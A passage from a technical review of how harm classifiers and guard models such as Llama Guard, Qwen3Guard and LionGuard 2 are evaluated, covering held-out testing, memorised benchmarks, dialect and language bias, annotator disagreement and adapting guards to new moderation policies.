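Fomin compared the Llama-3.1-8B probe with Llama-3.1-8B itself as a prompted judge and with two guards from Meta. PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier that detects jailbreaks and prompt injection, and Llama Guard 3 is a model that detects harmful conversations. In each row, the probe's threshold gives it the same false positive rate on harmless datasets as the other tool.

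| Tool | False positive rate | Harmful requests caught by the tool | Harmful requests caught by the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 45.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97.4% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 4.4% | 85.8% | 67.0% |

Llama Guard 3 detects plain harmful requests far better than the probe does. The comparison is uneven, however, because LODO kept each test dataset out of the probe's training data but could not keep it out of Meta's. AdvBench had been public since 2023, and Meta released Llama Guard 3 in 2024, so its training data could have included AdvBench. PromptGuard 2 scores poorly partly because it was not designed to detect plain harmful requests.

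The judge is the most informative comparison because it is the same language model that supplies the probe's embeddings. It caught 19 percentage points more than the probe, so the model has information about harm that a probe trained on other sources fails to extract. Wang and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B judge did even better, and the judges' instructions may explain part of the difference. Fomin tried four versions of the instructions, and the false positive rate on one set of harmless prompts ranged from 0.5% to 18.9%.

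The best threshold for a probe varied widely between sources in Fomin's held-out tests, from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also reports that a threshold set on one dataset did not suit another. In an independent dataset, its probes for harmful requests wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. These probes kept a similar AUC when the researchers moved them to updated versions of the language model, so a stable AUC does not guarantee a stable false positive rate.

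David and Fomin's results from October 2026 show that a classifier with a high AUC can still miss most malicious prompts. Their plain Llama-3.1-8B probe had an average AUC of 0.90 on held-out datasets, but at a threshold that allowed 1% false positives it caught only 31% of malicious prompts on average and 24% on HarmBench. Their added instruction raised average recall to 51% and HarmBench recall to 45% when it named the classes "malicious" and "benign". With the meaningless labels, AUC rose almost as much, but average recall fell to about 22%. The wording of the labels therefore matters at the strict thresholds that busy services need.

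### Guard models on new and possibly memorised prompts

An outside researcher cannot run LODO on a finished guard model without its training data and a lot of computing power. For classifiers that researchers train themselves, *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) demonstrates an alternative that requires only one round of training. It used 18 datasets for training, reserved nine others, including ToxicChat, for testing, and removed duplicates within and between datasets. However, existing guard models compared with these classifiers may have been trained on any of the nine test datasets.

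One way to test a classifier on data it has never seen is to write new prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate model on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, with accuracy falling from 56.2% to 49.7%.

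These gaps are partly due to the different mix of labels in the two sets. Harmless prompts made up more than a third of the public set but only ten of the 145 new prompts, so a guard that rarely flags anything would score much worse on the new set even if it missed the same share of the harmful prompts. Young's totals are detailed enough to estimate recall separately, and the last two columns show estimates calculated from them.

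| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The drop is real for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard. It mostly disappears for Llama Guard 3, because that guard missed about four fifths of the harmful prompts in both sets. Granite's gap is small, but it caught only half of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless ones. Young suggests judging guards mainly by how well they generalise, but a guard that guessed at random would have no gap.

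Young considers memorised benchmarks a possible cause but acknowledges the study can't prove it. The new prompts were also meant to be hard to recognise, and some of their labels are debatable. For example, one published prompt is a general question about protecting against fraud, which many policies would allow. A fairer test of memorisation would compare old and new prompts of the same kind and difficulty.

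*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even starker contrast for a public detector from the company ProtectAI. The detector had an F1 of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data and 0.000 on 200 prompts from another benchmark, JBB-Behaviors. *GuardNet* interprets this as memorisation, but Fomin's results suggest a simpler explanation for the zero. In those results, what appears to be the same detector caught 74% of jailbreak attempts but none of the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench. ProtectAI built it to find prompt injection, and the harmful prompts in JBB-Behaviors are mostly plain requests, so it probably failed because that benchmark tests for something else. The zero is therefore poor evidence of memorisation, though memorisation may still have contributed to the perfect score.

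### Shared shortcuts, evasion and live traffic

A held-out dataset exposes a shortcut only if the cue stops working there. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) found that question-answering datasets differ greatly in how well they reveal known shortcuts. How well a dataset revealed shortcuts also had no clear relation to how good it was for training. TriviaQA revealed shortcuts best, yet models trained on it relied on them almost five times as much as models trained on some other datasets. Researchers can reduce the risk of missing a shortcut by holding out datasets with different origins and formats, and Fomin suggests using the source classifier to check how distinct they are.

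LODO is also a poor measure of how well a classifier resists deliberate evasion. The prompts in a held-out dataset are fixed, and nobody wrote them in response to the classifier under test. A determined user can keep rewording a request until it passes, so a classifier with a small LODO gap may still be easy to evade. Fomin recommends separate adversarial testing for this reason.

Live traffic differs from benchmarks in its mix of subjects and, above all, in its share of harmful messages. At the usual threshold of 0.5, Fomin's probe caught 69.7% of harmful requests and flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts. About 90% of its flags would be correct if 47% of prompts were harmful, but only about 5% if one in 200 were. An operator can get a more realistic estimate by labelling a random sample of the service's own messages and keeping it out of training. If one in 200 messages were harmful, though,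 a sample of 10,000 would measure the false positive rate well but recall only roughly, because it would contain only about 50 harmful messages.

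## Testing on new user populations

Operators can get a realistic test by labelling a random sample of their own traffic, but most of that sample comes from their largest group of users, and a classifier can do well on this group and badly on a smaller one. A new population is any group that differs in language, dialect, region, age or purpose from the people who wrote or labelled the training data. Teenagers who write in slang and nurses who ask about overdoses are new populations for a classifier trained on text from neither group. Wu and colleagues' test on ToxicChat also involved a change of population, from the crowdworkers who produced HH-RLHF to visitors trying a public demo.

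### Scoring each group separately

Evaluation by group means calculating recall and the false positive rate for each group as well as for everyone together. If 95% of a service's harmless messages come from a group with a false positive rate of 2%, and the other 5% come from a group with a rate of 20%, the overall rate is only 2.9%.

| | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
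| Harmless messages | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 190 | 100 | 290 |
| False positive rate | 2% | 20% | 2.9% |

The overall false alarm rate of 2.9% is close to the larger group's 2%, but the smaller group receives a third of all false alarms. If errors are independent, someone in the smaller group who sends ten harmless messages has an 89% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 18% for someone in the larger group.

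A classifier can have a low false positive rate for a group and still serve that group poorly. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested a keyword filter on Hindi written in Latin letters. The filter flagged no harmless sentences, but it also missed every hateful one, because its Hindi word list was in the Devanagari script. Comparing languages by false positives alone would have suggested that the filter treated Hindi speakers best.

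Researchers should fix the threshold before the test, at the value the service will use. If they pick the best threshold for each group after seeing the results, they hide a common source of unequal treatment, which is that a classifier can give one group's harmless messages higher scores than another's. In the tests by Sabadin and colleagues, the typical score that a multilingual toxicity classifier gave to harmless sentences ranged from 0.03 in French to 0.83 in Portuguese. AUC is still a useful additional measure because it shows whether a different threshold could help a group or whether the classifier can't rank that group's messages by toxicity.

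Researchers often summarise the results with a worst-group score, such as the lowest recall or the highest false positive rate in any group. This shows poor results in a small group that an overall score could hide, but the worst score is also the most likely to look bad partly by chance.

### How many messages a group needs

A random sample of 1,000 harmless messages from the service in the example would contain only about 50 from the smaller group. A confidence interval shows how much a rate measured on so few messages could be off. The Wilson interval, which works well for small samples, is

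(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of messages, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If the classifier flags 10 of the 50 messages, the interval runs from 11% to 33%. If it flags 100 of 500, the interval narrows to 17% to 24%. If it flags none of the 50, the interval runs from 0% to 7%, whereas the simpler textbook formula would give a width of zero.

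When many groups are compared, the best and worst results will differ by chance even if the classifier treats every group equally. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten groups that all had a true error rate of 10%. With 100 messages per group, the average gap between the best and worst was 9.2 percentage points, and with 400 it was still 4.6.

They recommend a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the verdicts among the groups, keeping group sizes fixed, to measure how large a gap arises by chance. They advise against the common method of resampling the data to compute a confidence interval for the gap. In their simulations, these nominal 95% intervals contained a true gap of 10 points only 64% to 76% of the time.

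If a classifier's error rate is 10% for one group, a test needs about 200 messages per group for an 80% chance of detecting that another group's rate is 10 points higher, and about 800 per group to detect a 5-point difference. To compare recall, all of these messages must be toxic. If a group sends 5% of the traffic and 7.1% of its messages are toxic, as in ToxicChat, an operator would have to label about 56,000 random messages to find 200 toxic ones from that group. If only one in 200 of the group's messages were toxic, the operator would have to label 800,000. Operators therefore need to sample small groups more heavily or ask people from those groups to write test messages.

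### African American English

The best-known evidence of dialect bias comes from social media. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers and estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary. In the smaller collection, of about 25,000 tweets, the correlation between African American English and the label "offensive" was 0.42.

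A classifier trained on this collection learned to associate African American English with offensiveness. It wrongly flagged 46.3% of the African American English tweets that crowdworkers had not labelled offensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in the English more typical of white users. Yet its accuracy was higher on African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%. The two figures for African American English are compatible only if the crowdworkers had labelled at least 87% of those test tweets offensive. A classifier that flags nearly everything from a group will look accurate if the annotators did the same.

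Sap and colleagues then ran the classifier on other tweets. It labelled tweets in African American English offensive about twice as often as tweets in white-aligned English. When they grouped tweets by the race users had reported in a survey, the ratio was 1.5. These ratios are weaker evidence than the false positive rates, because Sap and colleagues assumed that neither group's tweets were more offensive on average. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found a bias in the same direction with classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

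Part of the problem was in the labels. Sap and colleagues asked new crowdworkers whether tweets could offend anyone, and told some of them which dialect a tweet was probably in. For tweets in African American English, 42.5% of answers were "yes" without this information and 33.1% with it. The tweets were the same, so the difference came from what the annotators were told about the dialect.

### Dialect tests from 2025 and 2026

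Dialect still affects how newer language models judge toxicity. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, wrote 20 messages in both standard American English and African American English and asked 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether each was toxic. All but one model answered "yes" more often for the African American English versions, and the average difference across all 19 was 9.1 percentage points.

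Models from nine organisations agreed, so a quirk of one company's training is unlikely to explain the result. But Törnberg tested each model on the same 20 pairs of messages 50 times, which doesn't show how the models would respond to other messages. He also added the dialect features systematically, so the messages may contain more of them than people normally use.

The bias also affects reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that these models agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on African American English than on white mainstream English. One likely reason is that training data contains few examples of the dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites an estimate that it makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, partly because automatic quality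 and toxicity filters remove it disproportionately.

Dialect does not always increase false alarms. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) compared three filters' verdicts on 4,616 requests for images with their verdicts on the same requests after GPT-5.4 rewrote them in five dialects of English.

- NSFW-T, a small open-source classifier, flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. In Jamaican English the rate fell to 8.0%.
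- LatentGuard, which compares a prompt's embedding with those of harmful concepts, caught 37.3% of harmful prompts in standard English and 52.4% in African American English.
- OpenAI's moderation service caught 30.0% of harmful prompts in standard English, 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English.

LatentGuard flags more harmful prompts when they are written in dialect than in standard English. Kim and colleagues call this over-flagging, but flagging a harmful prompt is correct. The result does show that LatentGuard's score depends on dialect as well as content. OpenAI's service flags slightly fewer harmful prompts in dialect, but that drop of a few points matters less than the 70% of harmful prompts it missed in standard English.

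To check whether the filters were reacting to unusual spelling in general, the researchers added random typos to the standard prompts until they had moved as far in embedding space as the dialect versions had. The typos did not reproduce the largest effects. By the earlier definition, the dialect features that NSFW-T reacts to are shortcuts, because they carry no information about what the requested picture would show.

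Kim and colleagues removed the gap by retraining the NSFW-T architecture. One version used equal shares of standard English and the five dialects, without increasing the total amount of data. Another kept the unbalanced data but drew each training batch evenly from every combination of dialect and label. Most of the gain came from this balancing, and a more complicated method that minimises loss on the worst-scoring group added little. However, GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect prompts for both training and testing, so the retrained filter may partly have learned that model's imitation of each dialect.

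None of these tests covers a chat guard model such as WildGuard or Qwen3Guard. A guard trained on more varied data might do better than NSFW-T, but language models labeled Qwen3Guard's training data, so the labels could have a bias like the one Törnberg measured.

### Guard models in eleven languages

Guard models have been tested directly in languages other than English. Sabadin and colleagues ran PolyGuard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard on HateCheck and its multilingual version, whose sentences native speakers wrote or checked. The hateful sentences contained no slurs or swear words. The harmless ones resembled hate speech, for example by quoting an insult to condemn it, so the false positive rates are far higher than they would be on ordinary traffic.

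| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Hate caught | AUC | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | Hate caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 91.4% | 0.84 | 60.7% | 99.3% | 0.87 |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 90.7% | 0.81 | 63.5% | 95.7% | 0.82 |
| Polish | 31.1% | 81.4% | 0.77 | 63.9% | 97.1% | 0.79 |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 36.6% | 0.59 | 69.0% | 84.1% | 0.59 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 22.9% | 0.54 | 56.7% | 60.0% | 0.54 |

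The two guards make different mistakes in Arabic, but their AUCs are equally low, so changing the threshold would only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. The sentences were clear enough for individual native speakers to reach a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of harmless sentences passed) of 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi.

A larger model helped most in the languages where the smaller one already did best. Increasing Qwen3Guard from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters raised the average AUC from 0.65 to 0.81 in the nine languages other than Arabic and Hindi. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54. The list of languages in a model's training data is also a poor guide to how well it will do in each, since PolyGuard's training data included both Arabic and Hindi.

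Sabadin and colleagues conclude that PolyGuard wrongly flags Arabic more often than any other language, and misses hate speech in Arabic more often than in any language except Hindi. Their permutation test does not support the first claim. PolyGuard's false positive rates differed by 12.3 points between the best and worst languages, and chance alone would produce a gap of about 12.6. The differences in missed hate speech were much larger than chance would produce.

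All three guards were built to judge requests to a chatbot, not hate speech, so the absolute scores may understate how well they work. However, the choice of task does not easily explain the failure in Arabic and Hindi, because the guards did much better on the same task in nine other languages. The researchers work for or advise a company that develops competing detection methods, although they tested none of its products.

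### Carrying toxicity features from English to other languages

A developer with few labelled messages in a language might train a classifier on English messages and hope that the language model represents toxicity similarly in both languages. Two studies have tested this with SAE features, using a multilingual dataset made for research on rewriting toxic text. The dataset's examples are probably toxic mainly because of their wording, so neither study tests detection of polite requests for harmful help.

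In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) took SAE features from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and added up each feature's activations over a text. They set each total to 1 if it was above 1 and to 0 otherwise, then trained a logistic regression on these values. Training and testing in the same language worked best, with an F1 above 0.99 in English. Classifiers trained in English scored 15% to 20% lower on Spanish, Russian and German. Translating the messages into English first did no better than training on the original language.

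The transfer suggests that some features respond to toxicity in several languages, but the loss shows that a good English score does not hold in other languages. The study is less clear about whether SAE features are the best way to transfer a classifier. Gallifant and colleagues say that the full set of SAE features is better than a small selection, yet they report that the small selection had a higher mean F1 and varied less. They also gave the SAE classifier information from every token but the ordinary probe only the last token, an unequal comparison of the kind Kantamneni and colleagues had criticised.

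The Qwen team used a simpler classifier in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs for its own models. For each of 13 languages, the team took 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts and calculated, for every feature f,

Δ = share of toxic texts in which f is active − share of clean texts in which f is active

The classifier uses up to ten features with the highest Δ and labels a text toxic if any of them is active anywhere in it. It has no weights to train. A feature active in 85% of toxic texts and 5% of clean ones, for example, would have a Δ of 0.80. A moderator could see which word had activated a feature. In English, this rule reached an F1 above 0.90 on 1,000 other texts. With a tenth of the labelled data, it reached about 99% of its full performance.

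Features chosen in English worked well in Russian and French, less well in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic. Related languages shared more of their highest-ranked features, especially in the middle layers of the model. Features transferred better in Qwen3-8B, the larger of the two models tested, than in the 1.7-billion-parameter version.

Half of the test texts were toxic, so a rule that flagged everything would have an F1 of 67. The best scores come from whichever layer did best on the test texts, which slightly favours the method, although choosing the layer by Δ alone usually gave one nearly as good. *Qwen-Scope* does not compare the rule with an ordinary linear probe trained on the same texts. The rule's main advantage is that a developer can adapt it to a new language with a few hundred labelled examples and see why it flagged a message.

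### Singapore's mixed language

Many people mix languages within a sentence, and testing a classifier on standard English or standard Chinese gives little evidence of how it handles such sentences. Singlish, spoken in Singapore, combines English with words and grammar from Chinese languages, Malay and Tamil. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) give the example of "jump down MRT track" (the MRT is the city's metro). Singaporeans use the phrase to express frustration, but most guard models treat it as a sign of self-harm.

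*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that the Singapore government uses for such text. The classifier sends each message to an OpenAI embedding model, which returns 3,072 numbers, and passes these to a small neural network with 0.85 million parameters. The network gives one overall verdict and separate scores for six kinds of harm. Only the network is trained, which takes about a minute on an ordinary processor. Fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 instead took 16 hours on a specialised chip and gave similar results, with an F1 of 82.1 against 82.9 on the team's own test data and 89.8 against 85.8 on a Singlish benchmark.

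The training set had 26,207 texts: 20,333 comments from Singaporean forums, 2,098 comments that a language model had rewritten as requests to a chatbot, and 3,776 texts from public English datasets. Training on the local comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3, compared with 45.3 for the public English data alone and 81.5 for the two together. Tan and colleagues conclude that local data matters most. But their final training set has more than five times as many local comments as public English texts, so the amount of data may explain part of the difference.

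Machine translations did not work as a substitute for local text. F1 fell when the team added comments that GPT-4o-mini had translated into Malay and Tamil, perhaps because the translations lost some of the toxicity. F1 also depended heavily on the embedding model, ranging from 44.6 to 88.1 on Singlish across six models with the same small network.

The Singlish benchmark, RabakBench, was built by Chua and colleagues and contains 1,341 Singlish texts with translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Some texts are forum comments, others are comments rewritten as chatbot requests, and about a fifth were written by language models to make existing guards fail. People who know Singlish removed unnatural texts. The table gives F1 scores for five of the thirteen guards tested, and its last row is calculated from the share of unsafe texts, 76.6%.

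| Guard | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 | 81.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 | 63.6 |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 | 47.3 |
| Perspective API | 37.8 | 50.5 | 24.3 | 1.0 | 28.4 |
| Flagging every text | 86.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 |

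Chua and colleagues contrast WildGuard's average score of 47.3 with its reported 86.1 on English benchmarks. Most of that drop comes from Malay and Tamil. On Singlish alone, WildGuard scored 78.9, close to the best guards.

The last row shows a weakness in the benchmark. More than three quarters of the texts are unsafe, so a program that flagged everything would have a higher average F1 than any of the thirteen guards. A guard gets little credit for correctly passing harmless Singlish, even though wrongly flagging local expressions is one of the failures the benchmark was meant to reveal. Recall and the false positive rate would together show whether a guard flags too much. *BabelSafe* (2026), a newer multilingual benchmark, reports both alongside F1 for the 11 guards it compares.

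LionGuard 2 scored 88.1 on the Singlish part of RabakBench and 66.6 on the Tamil part. OpenAI's moderation service scored 64.0 on the Singlish part. The comparison favours LionGuard 2 because the same team built LionGuard 2 and RabakBench, and the same three language models labelled the training data and the benchmark. The team chose those models for their agreement with six human annotators, but LionGuard 2 would be marked correct for repeating any mistakes the models share. The team also targeted OpenAI's service and four other guards, but not LionGuard 2, when generating texts meant to make guards fail.

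*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) points out that RabakBench mostly reflects people talking to each other, since much of it comes from online forums. *SEA-SafeguardBench* instead offers prompts and responses that native speakers wrote or checked in seven Southeast Asian languages. *AfriGuard* (2026) provides similar data for ten African languages and a guard model trained on that data.

### When annotators disagree

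A lower score for one group may mean that the classifier makes more mistakes on that group's messages, or that the people who labelled the test data judge harm differently from the group. Suppose a general panel of annotators labels 30 of 100 messages from a community as toxic. A panel from the community labels only 15 of the 100 as toxic, all of them among those 30, and considers the other 15 friendly teasing. A classifier that matches the community's judgement exactly has a precision of 100% and a recall of 50% on the general panel's labels, for an F1 of 67. A classifier that matches the general panel exactly also gets 67 on the community's labels, so the score alone doesn't show whose judgement is right.

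In the French part of the test by Sabadin and colleagues, native speakers labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences hateful, and their balanced accuracy against the official labels was only 0.70. All three guard models scored as well as the native speakers or better. Because the native speakers disagreed with the official labels so often, the French part is a poor test of whether guards understand hate speech as well as people do.

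Disagreement is common even within one panel. In the study by Sap and colleagues, pairs of crowdworkers agreed 76% of the time on whether a tweet could offend anyone, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.30 for whether a tweet offended the crowdworkers personally.

Some disagreements between annotators come from their attitudes. Sabadin and colleagues cite later work from 2022, in which Sap and a different team found that annotators with more racist beliefs were less likely to label anti-Black language toxic and more likely to label African American English toxic. A classifier trained on the majority vote of such annotators would miss more anti-Black language and wrongly flag more African American English.

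Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues created the DICES dataset (2023) to show how judgements of chatbot safety differ between demographic groups. Many raters from different backgrounds judged the same chatbot conversations, and the dataset records each individual rating with the rater's demographic group. This lets researchers score a classifier against each group's judgements instead of a single majority label.

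### One label, group labels or the spread of opinion

One argument for a single label is that a service has to allow or block each message under rules that users can know in advance. A written policy can settle many disagreements, and better-informed annotators can settle others. Sap and colleagues' experiment supports this, since annotators who knew the dialect judged the same tweets differently. If the original labels came from misunderstanding, they should be corrected, not preserved as another point of view. A single label also avoids treating prejudice as equal to knowledge of a dialect.

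A single label depends on who is chosen for the panel, and a majority can outvote the few people who understand a phrase. Separate labels for each group preserve that knowledge. A Singaporean panel would recognise the metro expression as a complaint, and a panel of people targeted by a slur might distinguish friendly use from abuse better than outsiders could. Researchers can also use separate labels to check whether a classifier agrees with one group much more often than with another.

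Group-specific labels are easier to defend for testing a classifier than for enforcing different rules for different users. Enforcement would require the service to know or guess each user's group, which is often a sensitive attribute. Members of a group also disagree among themselves, and a message may have a writer from one group and a reader from another.

A classifier can also predict the spread of opinion. If three of ten annotators call a message toxic, its training label becomes 0.3 instead of 0, and the cross-entropy loss is

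loss = −0.3 ln p − 0.7 ln(1 − p)

This is smallest at p = 0.3, so the classifier learns to estimate what share of annotators would object. The service can then block messages that nearly everyone considers toxic and send contested ones to a moderator. It still has to choose the thresholds and pay for several ratings per training message instead of one.

The average can also hide disagreement between groups. Suppose a panel has 80 members from one group and 20 from another. The label is 0.2 if everyone in the smaller group finds a message threatening and nobody in the larger group does, but it is also 0.2 if a fifth of each group finds it threatening. In the first case the panel has probably found a threat that outsiders don't recognise, while in the second the message is borderline. Developers can tell these cases apart only if they store each rating with the rater's group.

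## Testing on new moderation policies

A new moderation policy changes the correct labels of some messages but not the messages themselves, whereas new users send new messages that may be judged by the same rules. For example, a children's service might forbid all instructions for getting past locks, while a locksmiths' forum might forbid only help with breaking into other people's property.

| Message | Children's service | Locksmiths' forum |
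|---|---|---|
| "How do I pick the lock on a front door?" | Violation | Allowed |
| "How do I get into my neighbour's house while she's away?" | Violation | Violation |
| "Who invented the modern door lock?" | Allowed | Allowed |

A classifier that receives only the message gives the first question the same verdict on both services, so it is wrong on one of them however well it recognises harm. A test with only messages like the other two would not reveal this error.

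### How taxonomies divide the same ground

Most guard models learn their policy from a taxonomy, a list of harm categories that annotators or language models use to label the training examples. These lists vary greatly in detail.

| Guard model | Harm categories |
|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 4 |
| WildGuard | 13, in 4 domains |
| Llama Guard | 14 |
| MD-Judge | 66, in 6 domains |
| SingGuard | More than 80, in 8 domains |

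WildGuard's category for toxic language and hate speech has no definition, according to *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how moderation models treat reclaimed slurs. An operator therefore can't tell from the documentation whether the category covers a slur that members of a group use among themselves.

Two taxonomies can also cover the same harms but divide them into different categories. In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) built one taxonomy for training a guard model and another for testing it, and no category in one exactly matches a category in the other. The training taxonomy has 15 categories for hate and abuse, while the test taxonomy has four. Sexual content is divided by how explicit it is in the training taxonomy and by consent in the test taxonomy.

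Guards with different taxonomies often disagree about the same text. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard had a Cohen's kappa of 0.604, while Llama Guard's kappa was 0.340 with MD-Judge and 0.301 with Qwen3Guard. The paper links this pattern to the origins of the taxonomies. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard use ones from academic research, whereas Llama Guard's comes from Meta's usage policy and puts more weight on privacy and intellectual property. The guards also differ in their training data and underlying models, so the taxonomies may explain only part of the disagreement.

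To test a classifier on somebody else's dataset, researchers have to map one set of categories onto another, and differences between the categories can be counted as classifier errors. Suppose a researcher treats dataset A's category for weapons of any kind as equivalent to dataset B's category for illegal weapons. Of 100 messages in A's category, 60 concern illegal weapons and 40 concern legal ones, such as hunting rifles. A classifier that has learned B's rule perfectly flags only the 60, so its recall is 60% when measured against A's labels. A classifier that has learned A's rule perfectly flags all 100, so its precision is 60% when measured against B's labels. Both have an F1 of 75%, even though each applies its own rule without error.

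Published scores show the same effect. *SingGuard* (2026), a report from Ant Group's AI security lab, scores the same verdicts from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard twice on each benchmark, counting "controversial" once as unsafe and once as safe. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, F1 is 68.0 when "controversial" counts as unsafe and 79.6 when it counts as safe. On SorryBench, a collection of unsafe requests, F1 is 79.6 when it counts as unsafe and 61.9 when it counts as safe. Neither mapping suits both benchmarks.

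### Thresholds, separate outputs and new labels

The simplest way to adapt a classifier to a new policy is to move its threshold, which makes it stricter or more lenient but doesn't change how it ranks messages. Suppose a classifier gives the lock-picking question a score of 0.4 and an insult aimed at another user a score of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.25, the children's service blocks both. The locksmiths' forum needs to allow the question and block the insult, but any threshold low enough to block the insult also blocks the question.

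A separate output for each harm category solves this problem. If the question scores 0.4 for crime and the insult scores 0.3 for harassment, the forum can set its crime threshold at 0.6 and its harassment threshold at 0.2. An older moderation service from the French AI company Mistral works this way. In an example from Mistral's documentation, an operator sets the threshold for sexual content at 0.1, and the service blocks a message that scores 0.3. But separate outputs only distinguish between the existing categories, so if lock-picking and car theft both count as crime, the forum can't allow one and block the other.

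Retraining on new labels can teach the classifier that distinction, provided the embedding separates the two subjects. Training is quick, but finding and relabelling the affected examples takes much longer. The new labels can also introduce a shortcut. If every newly permitted example comes from the locksmiths' forum, the forum's jargon will predict the "harmless" label, and the classifier may pass a burglar's message that uses it.

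*Case as Judge* describes a way to use new labels without retraining. Its system keeps a library of labelled messages and retrieves those similar enough to a new message, and each retrieved message counts as a vote for its current label. When the policy changes, the operator relabels the stored messages it affects and leaves the embedding model unchanged. Someone still has to decide which messages those are, and a new message unlike anything in the library gets no votes.

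### Models that read the policy

A policy-reading model receives the policy, π, as text together with the message. In the earlier notation, it estimates P(y | x, π), whereas an ordinary classifier estimates P(y | x). Changing π can change the verdict without changing the model's weights.

OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard by further training its open gpt-oss models, which have 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The model reasons in writing about how the policy applies and then gives a label, and the operator can choose low, medium or high reasoning effort. In its main internal test, OpenAI supplied several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right. The larger version scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for gpt-oss at the same size and 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking. Accuracy on each policy can be much higher than these scores. With five policies and independent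 errors, for example, 46.3% would mean about 86% correct on each. OpenAI doesn't state how many policies it used or whether the model had seen them in training, so the test doesn't show how well the model adapts to new ones.

Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained *DynaGuard* to check a chatbot's replies against any rules an operator writes, including business rules such as "Do not give discounts". They started with about 500 handwritten rules, used language models to expand them to 5,000, and combined these into 40,000 policies. Language models then wrote conversations to go with the policies. GPT-4o labelled each conversation one rule at a time, because language models judge a single rule more reliably than a long list. DynaGuard gets the whole list and has to detect whether the chatbot broke any rule on it. They trained it on equal amounts of this material and older safety data.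 A third of the training examples included written reasoning, so DynaGuard can work with or without reasoning.

Shieldstral, which Mistral released in August 2026, has only 3 billion parameters and takes its policy as a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote violence?" It writes no reasoning and computes its score by comparing the logits for "yes" and "no", much as a guard model can compare those for "unsafe" and "safe". Calvi and colleagues trained it on 54.1 million examples, many of which pair one text with two questions. For example, a description of a kidnapping might be paired with a question about kidnapping, where the right answer is "yes", and a question about a related harm that the text doesn't contain, where it is "no". A model that only detects whether a text is harmful would answer both questions the same way and get one wrong.

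SingGuard, from June 2026, comes closest to training on the lock-picking problem. Its developers noticed that guards often learn a fixed link between surface patterns and safety labels, so adding a new policy to the prompt may not change their verdicts. They therefore narrowed rules, widened them or added exemptions, and relabelled the same messages under the edited rules. SingGuard can give a verdict immediately, go through the rules one by one in writing, or go through them only when its initial verdict is uncertain. It also names the rule that a message breaks.

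### Rules absent from training

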